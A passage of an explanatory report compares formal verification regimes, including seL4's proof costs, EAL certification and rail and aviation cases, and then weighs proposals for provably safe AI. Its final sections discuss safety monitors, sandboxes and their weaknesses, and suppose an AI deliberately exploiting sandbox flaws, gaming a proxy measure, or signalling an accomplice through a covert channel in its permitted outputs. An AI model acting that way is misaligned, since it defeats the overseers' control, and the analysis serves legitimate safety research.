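| Orange Book class A1 | Interface of a kernel of about 10,000 lines (SCOMP) | The design obeys the Bell–LaPadula rules | 4 evaluations | Five years of evaluation for Blacker | Vendors, and government for Blacker | The Common Criteria took its place |
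| EAL6 and EAL7 | Selected policies of a chip, or the design of a data diode | The policies hold and, at EAL7, the design agrees with them | 49 EAL6 certificates in 2024, and about 8 at EAL7 in ten years | Not public | Chip and diode makers | EAL6 is growing, and the EU has moved both levels into EUCC |
| NSA separation kernel profile | One small kernel | Information flows only as the configuration allows | 1, with two certificates | Nearly three and a half years | Apparently Green Hills, helped by its aviation business | The NSA withdrew it in 2011 |
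| DO-178C, with proof replacing tests | Most of 3,315 C functions, one at a time (Airbus) | Each function fulfils its contract | No public list, but mostly Airbus | No separate certificate | Airbus | In force, with proof optional |
| SIL4 with the B method | 86,000 lines of Ada (line 14) | The code implements its specification | About 100 lines for Alstom's system alone | Three years from RATP's demand for B to opening | Operators and suppliers | In force, with proof optional |

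The times are hard to compare, because some cover only the evaluation and others the whole project.

The security regimes required proof, but only of the design. Developers proved code mainly in aviation and rail, where the standards left proof optional. A likely reason is that a company that can choose whether to do a proof wants it to save other work. A code proof can replace unit tests, as it did at Airbus and on line 14, but after a design proof, developers still have to do all the testing of the code.

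### What it cost to prove seL4

Companies that sought a high security certificate paid for proof and evaluation together, and rarely published either cost. The best separate figures for proof come from seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating system core that leaves file systems and device drivers to ordinary programs. In July 2009, an Australian research team finished proving that seL4's C code implements its specification. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives the kernel's size at the time as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the code that starts the kernel.

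Klein et al. (2014) break down the effort as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specification and proof that the C code meets it | 11.5 |
| Proofs that the kernel protects data from tampering and disclosure | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

The first three rows come to $362 per line of code. The team counted the hours for the security proofs week by week, but its figures for the kernel and the correctness proof are rough estimates. With the tools already built, it expected a similar kernel to take only 8 person-years, or $127 a line.

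Comparing seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier research kernel built in similar circumstances without proof, gives a fairer idea of how much proof adds to the cost. Pistachio cost between a third and half as much as seL4, according to *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016).

Tests and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the attempt to prove that the code matched the low-level design found another 144. Under EAL7, people check that match by reading the code. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places the programmers had forgotten to update. The testing had been fairly light, so these figures do not show that proof would find nine times as many bugs as a full Level A test campaign.

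### The comparison with EAL6

The seL4 team often compares its cost with an industry rule of thumb that EAL6 costs $1,000 per line. Trustworthy Systems calculates that, at that rate, a conventional EAL6 project for a kernel of seL4's size would have cost $8.7 million and given less assurance. Klein et al. acknowledge that their 2009 paper gave the figure as $10,000 per line, which they call an "embarrassing typo".

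The $1,000 figure is poorly sourced. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* cites a talk by Bill Hart at a 2004 conference on software-defined radio. Gernot Heiser of the University of New South Wales, where the seL4 team now works, attributes the figure to Green Hills in the lecture slides *Verification and seL4* (2023). But the evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B began only in April 2005, so a figure from 2004 cannot be its actual cost.

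The two figures also cover different work. According to Heiser's slides, the $1,000 covers design, implementation, evaluation and certification. The $362 covers design, implementation and proof, but no laboratory fees, site inspections or attacks by an outside team. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", partly because the Common Criteria mostly concern security and the 2009 proof concerned correctness in general. Adding the security proofs and the check of the compiled program would raise seL4's cost to about $460 a line.

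The cost per line also depends on the price of labour. Klein's paper gives about $700 a line for 25 person-years, nearly twice the later paper's figure for almost the same work. For 8,700 lines, that implies about $240,000 per person-year, compared with $140,000 in the later paper.

Even with these corrections, seL4's proof looks affordable next to a conventional high-assurance project. But subtracting $362 from $1,000 does not give the cost of certification. Klein argues that verification is the most expensive part of the process but gives no breakdown, and nobody seems to have published what an EAL6 or EAL7 evaluation of seL4 would cost.

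### Still no top-level certificate

The proofs have continued to grow. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts them at well over a million lines, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 proof effort, reports two recent milestones:

- In June 2026 it finished the correctness proof for the version that lets critical and less critical real-time tasks share a processor, on RISC-V chips.
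- In August 2026 it completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm chips, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The proofs still cover only one processor core and do not rule out timing channels. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, they also leave out start-up code and the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach.

seL4 does not appear to have a Common Criteria certificate at any level. A contributor to the forum thread *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels* wrote that it could easily reach EAL7 "if someone bothered to get it certified". The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* is more careful. It argues that the proofs exceed what EAL7 asks of a design, but notes that a certificate also depends on tests, development procedures and a search for vulnerabilities. As far as the Foundation knows, nobody has qualified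 the proof tool, Isabelle/HOL, for DO-178C either. The Foundation also issued four major versions between November 2025 and autumn 2026, and a certificate for one would not automatically have covered the next.

By contrast, a related kernel, L4Re, received an EAL4+ certificate on 16 April 2026, according to ENISA's *L4Re Secure Separation Kernel CC 1.0.2* (2026) and PresseBox. That level requires no proof. A buyer who needs an official certificate can therefore choose L4Re but not seL4, although seL4 has a proof of its code.

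Proof saves a developer money on certification only if the rules give credit for it. According to the seL4 Summit programme (2026), June Andronick, who heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding formal verification to a draft EU standard for operating systems. The draft had not mentioned it, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of the code for memory errors. The drafters have accepted her proposals, but the standard was not final in September 2026.

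Some companies use seL4 without a certificate. Heiser reports that the carmaker NIO has used it in electric cars since 2024 and that seL4 also runs in national security systems. He says the main obstacle to wider use has been the difficulty of building a complete system on such a bare kernel.

### A small, stable component

Data diodes are the best support for the idea that proof succeeds on small things that rarely change. Size matters, according to Heiser, because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work. Complexity was also a problem for the NSA's profile. In his slides, Heiser summarises the agency's March 2010 paper as concluding that validation was infeasible for commodity hardware.

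This explanation is harder to apply to Line 14, whose proved code was about ten times the size of seL4. The square law can still hold if developers divide the work. Proving a specification of size n takes effort proportional to n², so proving ten separate parts of size n/10 takes 10 × (n/10)² = n²/10, a tenth as much. B lets developers divide a program this way, whereas the functions of a microkernel depend too much on each other. Heiser calls the calculation optimistic because the parts together usually need a longer specification than the whole. Still, it suggests that effort depends more on the size of the largest piece than on the total size.

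Small size also does not create demand. SCOMP's kernel was about as big as seL4, and Honeywell sold fewer than 30.

### A buyer who must buy

Security chips support this explanation, because European law obliges some buyers to use certified ones, though not at a level that requires proof.

Airbus is a harder case to fit, because it used proof to spend less on testing, and neither its customers nor the authorities required it. Governments have also supported proof without requiring anyone to buy it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the American defence research agency DARPA and Germany's Cyberagentur all fund work on seL4's proofs, and anyone can use the results.

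### A specification that captures the real hazard

The theorem about a data diode is that nothing the secret network does can affect the other side, which is very close to what buyers care about. At the other extreme, the formal models required at EAL6 did not cover the flaws that ROCA and EUCLEAK exploited.

EAL6 certificates nearly doubled in the years after researchers published the ROCA flaw. If buyers rewarded specifications that captured the hazard, the flaw should have hurt the market for EAL6 chips. The chip market therefore suggests that a regime can grow without good specifications, even though they make products safer.

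### Cheap recertification

Dassault's robustness checks support this explanation, because engineers could rerun them on later releases with little work.

Klein et al. found that the cost of proving seL4 again varied enormously with the kind of change:

| Change | Time to build | Time to repeat the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
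| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new kind of single-use permission for replies | Not stated | About 1 person-year |

Adding the single-use permissions changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. A developer therefore can't use the number of lines changed to predict how much work a new proof will take.

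INTEGRITY-178B does not fit the explanation well, because the NSA withdrew the profile even though extending the certificate to the F-35's display had taken only 22 days. The engineering company ABB is studying another way to save effort, by using seL4 to isolate the certified functions so that engineers can update the rest without recertifying everything.

### Where the known failures occurred

Sorting failures by location takes some judgement, and several could go in more than one row.

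| Location | Cases |
|---|---|
| Code that departed from its specification | Boeing 787 generators (probably), Malaysia Airlines 124 (disputed), Tsuen Wan collision |
| Wrong or incomplete specification | Boeing 737 MAX, Qantas 72, ROCA, Joo Koon collision (probably) |
| Wrong assumption about hardware or environment | EUCLEAK, A320 recall (suspected), seL4 cache fault |
| Configuration | Athena IDProtect card (probably) |
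| Outside the certified or proved part | seL4 virtual machine escape, East Rail supervision system (probably) |

A code proof most directly addresses the failures in the first row, and there is no sign that anyone had proved the code in those three systems. All the deaths in these cases came from the 737 MAX, which is in the second row. ROCA and EUCLEAK were already inside the certified boundary, so widening it would not have helped. The configuration row is probably short because customers who misconfigure a product seldom disclose it publicly.

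*seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) describes the two seL4 faults. The cache fault affected every earlier version on certain 32-bit Arm chips, including configurations covered by the proofs. A program with enough permissions could crash the whole system by unmapping part of its memory and then requesting cache maintenance on it, because the kernel did not check that the memory was still mapped. The standard toolkits for building seL4 systems do not give components those permissions. The proofs missed the fault because they assumed that cache operations worked correctly. Four months before the release, Heiser had listed kernel crashes among the failures that verification rules out, though he also stressed that the proofs depend on assumptions.

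The virtual machine escape was more serious because it let an attacker run any code inside the kernel, but it affected only an unproved configuration for Intel-type processors. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the flaws that the release fixed.

### Biases in the record

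Secrecy hides both failures and successes. The NSA did not publish its attacks on INTEGRITY-178B, the Dutch certification body withholds some certificates, and Heiser does not name the national security systems that use seL4. Klein et al. fill one gap by reporting that the proof for INTEGRITY-178B covered a detailed handwritten model, which was linked to the code by informal argument. However, they were describing a rival to their own kernel, and the vendor, Green Hills, had called that link formal.

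Most cost figures and many claims of faultless service come from people who sell, fund or invented the methods. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that experts who write about certification often know only one standard and have their own agenda. These accounts probably understate costs, especially those of training and abandoned work.

Projects that fail also leave less evidence. Klein et al. describe how a German-led project, Verisoft XT, set out to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V correct, then gave up and demonstrated some of its techniques on a much smaller program. A list of certified products omits such attempts, so it makes proof look like a safer investment than it is.

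There are also so few cases, with four A1 evaluations and one kernel under the NSA's profile, that a single company's decision can change the apparent result for a whole regime. No regime assigned similar products at random to proof or testing, and the products faced different dangers. Researchers deliberately searched Infineon's chips for weaknesses, whereas line 14's software mainly had to cope with ordinary faults, so its clean record is little evidence of how well it would have withstood an attack.

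## What the record suggests about requiring verified AI

The main proposals for requiring safety proofs for AI come from two position papers. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers run only software that carries a proof of its own safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should give quantitative safety guarantees, and that testing alone cannot support such guarantees. Both papers appeal to how governments already certify dangerous products. Critics cite the history of formal verification as evidence against the proposals.

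### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues describe has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI, or each of its outputs, satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI controls a town's water tank, where the level must stay between 100 and 900 centimetres. Every hour the AI decides how much water to add, and the world model assumes that the town uses between 20 and 50 centimetres. If the level is 800 and the AI proposes to add 100, the new level will be between 850 and 880, so the verifier accepts. If the AI proposes 150, the level could reach 930, so the verifier refuses. The check doesn't depend on how the AI made its choice.

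The world model also doesn't have to predict the town's consumption exactly, as long as the true figure is within the range. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, stresses this point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. But if a main closes and consumption falls to zero, the guarantee no longer applies. With the tank at 800, the verifier would accept any amount up to 120, and the tank could reach 920. Proponents therefore add a monitor that checks for differences between the world and the model and switches to a simpler backup controller if it finds one.

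Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which means no specification, to Level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. Level 3 covers limited properties that people can write by hand. Most properties that developers proved under the older regimes, such as one-way flow in a data diode, would be at Level 3.

The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. Martinez Suñe makes this point in response to the critic Andrew Dickson, who wrote that proponents expect failure rates of zero. Tegmark and Omohundro sound more absolute, arguing that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". They want drones, DNA synthesis machines and AI chips to check a proof before they act, starting with the systems that protect nuclear weapons and dangerous biological laboratories.

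### How both sides use precedent

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices face very strict certification, and argue that AI systems that are at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, in which a company must "prove" to government experts that a drug meets safety standards.

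Drug approval and flight software certification are good precedents for making the developer show that a product is safe before selling it. Drug companies do this with the results of clinical trials, and most makers of Level A flight software do it with tests, so neither regime is a precedent for formal proof, and neither shows what kind of evidence is best.

Bridges are a better example for the proponents. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This supports building mathematical models of dangerous systems, but engineers use such models to calculate loads and safety margins, not to prove that a bridge will never fall.

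Ammann cites cases closer to formal proof and says the approach is already useful in passenger aviation and railways. Ammann also mentions seL4 and credits HACMS, an American defence research programme, with showing that formal methods can "eliminate all exploitable bugs". The virtual machine escape in seL4 shows that such a claim holds only for the configurations that the proofs cover. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 too, but mainly for the "gargantuan effort" it took, which is why they want AI to do the proving.

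Critics point to the limits of such successes. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a landing computer for NASA's Perseverance Mars rover, but they proved nothing about whether the rover would land safely.

### The argument from the record

The sceptical case can be set out as follows:

1. The proofs that developers completed covered small components, or programs they could divide into small parts, and properties they could state exactly.
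2. Changing a proved component could cost far more than the change itself would suggest.
3. Many failures came from something that the proof had left out or taken for granted.
4. AI systems are bigger, harder to specify and more often changed, and they act in surroundings that are harder to model.
5. So if governments required proof of AI, either few systems would qualify, or developers would prove theorems that missed the main dangers.

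Class A1 illustrates the first outcome, and the EAL6 chips with the ROCA flaw illustrate the second. The argument is an analogy, so it is only as strong as the fourth premise, which is much more plausible for some AI systems than for others.

### A general AI model

The most obvious difficulty is the size of AI models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular tool for testing Python code and has been one of the proposals' main critics. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully.

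Treating the model's numbers as real numbers would make the proof easier, but the theorem might then be false of the actual program. A neural network does billions of additions, and computers can round the result of each one. In the common 32-bit format for fractional numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format has no room for the last digit. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. With real numbers, the two calculations would give the same result.

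The proponents mostly accept this. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proved systems "will generally not be neural networks", because neural networks are too messy. They would have AI discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof. Ammann largely agrees that model weights are intractable, and wants guarantees about the outputs instead. The size of the AI then stops mattering, as with the water tank, but the world model has to cover everything the AI's outputs might affect. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate.

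For a chatbot, that model would have to cover most of human life. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. If the rule instead covered only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, enforcing it would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable AI might then satisfy the measure while doing harm.

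Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that proof is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that proof is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, such as running power grids and supply chains, could together have a large effect, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage other AI systems could do. That is a reasonable case for funding the research but a weak one for requiring proof of every powerful AI, because the most widely used AI systems are chatbots or grew out of them.

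The second premise, about the cost of change, depends on what the proof covers. Retraining a model can alter all its parameters, so developers would probably have to redo any proof about them. But the owners of the water tank could replace the AI with a newer one without redoing any proof, because the verifier treats every AI the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect to spread the cost of specifications and verification methods over many systems, whereas developers have to repeat safety tests for each new model. The record of expensive re-proof is a poor guide to this design, at least until the town grows and the world model needs new figures.

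The third premise gets stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is one in a million and the AI takes one step per second. After a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, the guaranteed probability has fallen to 37 percent. This is only a lower limit, so the system might be much safer. But to guarantee the aviation target of less than one failure in a billion hours, ε would have to be below about 3 in 10 trillion. Engineers could not confirm that by testing, for the same reason they cannot test flight software for a billion hours.

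The two sides are far apart on DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to work only with a proof of safety. Critics reply that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes a more modest check that would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it could not infect anyone. Ammann admits that this test is beyond current capabilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

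Even if Ammann's check worked, it would show only that a virus could not infect people. The specification that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for the same machines also rules out sequences that could help someone make toxic chemicals.

### AI-written code, sandboxes and safety monitors

The argument from the record is much weaker against three narrower targets.

The first is ordinary software that an AI writes. Such a program is no harder to verify than one written by a person, and it may be easier if the AI writes it with proof in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The specification is mostly that the new program must behave like the old one, so nobody has to write one from scratch. Researchers have solved some simple cases, but not the general problem. A translation that meets this specification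 would also keep the old program's mistakes, so a perfect translation of the Boeing 787's generator software would still have cut off the power after 248 days.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with cybersecurity, where they think it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But the ROCA vulnerability let attackers calculate people's secret keys. An attacker with the right key has valid credentials, so such a theorem would have held throughout the attack.

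A sandbox limits what an AI program can reach on a computer. Separation kernels such as INTEGRITY-178B, which developers have already verified, do much the same job, and the property to prove is fairly precise. A sandbox would share their known weaknesses, including hardware that doesn't behave as the proof assumes and customers who set permissions wrongly. A capable AI might look for these weaknesses deliberately, so the attacks on security chips are a better guide than line 14's clean record.

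The AI could also misuse the outputs it is allowed to produce. In the water tank example, the verifier accepts any whole number from 0 to 120 when the level is 800. The AI could send an accomplice nearly seven bits of information an hour by choosing among those 121 amounts. Kernel developers struggled with this kind of covert channel in the 1970s. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the accepted answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, the designers could limit how much information the choice can carry, as the kernel developers did when they settled for slowing their channels.

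A safety monitor looks like the best candidate of the three. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system as long as a simple backup controller could still recover from whatever it does next. For the tank, the backup might follow this rule:

if the level is above 500, add nothing; otherwise add 50

Under the backup, a level above 500 falls by 20 to 50 in an hour, so it stays above 450. A level of 500 or below stays the same or rises by up to 30. A safe level therefore leads to another safe level, and by induction the backup can keep the tank safe indefinitely. The verifier has to check the AI only one hour ahead, because the backup can take over from any safe level. This proof is short, and nobody has to redo it when the AI changes.

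The design depends on an accurate gauge. If the gauge sticks at 500, the verifier will approve additions that make the tank overflow, and the backup will keep adding water. MCAS likewise relied on one sensor. The design also needs a safe state that the backup can reach. A train can usually stop, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

A buyer also has to know that the proof applies to their machine. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that somebody must also check that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Common Criteria certificates have a similar problem, since they cover an exact version and configuration that customers may not be using.

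### Cheaper proofs

The strongest reply to the argument from the record is that nearly all the costs in it come from proofs that people wrote by hand or with limited automatic help. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that verification has needed scarce, highly specialised labour, but they expect AI to do much of it. Tegmark and Omohundro made the same prediction in 2023, noting that an AI system from OpenAI had proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in a large formal collection in 2020 and that one from Meta had proved 82.6 percent two years later. Ammann later reported that the success rate on another test, miniF2F, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year.

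AI provers have also solved much harder problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated them into the language of Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A year later Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six new problems, and Lean checked its proofs. AI has since moved on to open research questions.

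These are theorems of mathematics, not proofs about products, and no certification body seems to have accepted an AI-written proof of a product's code yet. Proofs about programs can be harder because they may involve thousands of tedious cases and no elegant idea. Those cases are expensive for people to work through, but machines can do them in parallel. An AI that can prove hard mathematical theorems could probably also greatly reduce the cost of proving a kernel correct.

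Nobody has to trust an AI that finds a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check the proof, however it was found. Wagner and Cofer's proposal for flight software relies on the same idea.

Repeating a proof after a change should also become easier. This could matter more than making the first proof easier, because a vendor could repair a vulnerability and immediately prove the repaired version. The customer would still have to wait for a new certificate if the regime required new tests and a visit to the developer's site.

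This would have saved more work on some past projects than on others. For seL4, specifying the kernel and proving its code took about five times as much work as designing and writing it, so easier proof would have made a large difference. On line 14 and at Airbus, however, automatic tools already did most of the proving, so finding the proofs was no longer most of the work.

### Specifications, environments and judgement

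Products rarely come with a short specification that experts have already agreed on, as Olympiad problems do. An AI prover working from the obvious specification for Infineon's RSA library would still have proved the flawed library correct, though faster than a person would.

AI could also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it look for cases where two proposed specifications differ. For the midpoint function, one specification might require a result between lo and hi, and another a result halfway between them. An AI could point out that for 0 and 10, an answer of 0 satisfies the first but not the second. That would show which specification is weaker, but a person would still have to decide which one the customer wanted. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of this step, with AI helping them make the specification complete.

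World models are harder to delegate to AI because many of the facts in them come from measurement. Infineon could not have deduced what its chips emitted, nor Boeing how quickly pilots would react to several alarms at once. AI can search the scientific literature and suggest what to measure. But Ammann warns against fully automating the world model, since an AI could introduce errors accidentally or deliberately, and wants human experts to be able to audit all of it.

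Evaluators will still need judgement. Suppose an AI finds a new attack on an encryption method and proves that it works. A proof checker could confirm the proof, but cryptographers would have to work out whether the attack was practical against the key lengths in use and how soon customers needed to switch to another method.

Making proofs easy to produce might even make evaluation harder. A developer who can easily prove anything true about a product may submit hundreds of theorems, and the evaluator has to notice which important one is missing. Someone would also have to read the specifications, and an AI could produce one as long as the specification for Digital's VAX kernel every day.

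### Aviation and railway rules for machine learning

Regulators are already writing rules for machine learning, and the rules published so far rely mainly on evidence other than formal verification. In aviation, DO-178C expects developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning instead infers a function from data. Developers therefore can't trace an individual parameter in a neural network to a requirement.

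The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's first proposed rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Unmanned Airspace, apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI and reinforcement learning to follow. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names runway-overrun warning systems as the likely first applications, followed by traffic detection.

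| Document | What it covers | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General rules for trustworthy AI in aviation | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded by September |
| EASA's second proposal | Applying those rules to particular areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
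| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning | Draft went out for comment in August 2025 |
| EN 50716 | Railway software, including machine learning | Published in 2023 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes where the first two stood in September. EASA (2026) calls the concept paper the last planned under its current AI roadmap.

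A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on machine learning since 2019. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish the standard, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has also given a target of 31 December 2026. The standard does not seem to have come out yet. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls it a "process standard", which suggests that, like DO-178C, it will mostly govern how developers work.

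None of these aviation documents appears to require formal proof. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects, including clear requirements, representative data, robustness tests and monitoring in service, but doesn't mention formal proof. EASA also lets applicants choose their tools and methods, so proof will probably be optional, as it is under DO-333.

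In one passage that could still favour proof, EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need to be qualified if something else fully and independently verifies its output. An AI that writes flight software together with a machine-checkable proof might meet that condition, at least for the properties in the specification. The developer would then have to justify the checker and the specification, but not the AI.

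Railway rules are more discouraging. EN 50716 advises against machine learning at every safety integrity level, so a supplier who wanted to use a neural network in safety-critical signalling would have to argue against that advice. But railway interlockings already work much like the safety monitor that Ammann describes. If an AI requested routes instead of a human signaller, and had no other way to control the signals, a proof that the interlocking never allows conflicting routes would still hold.
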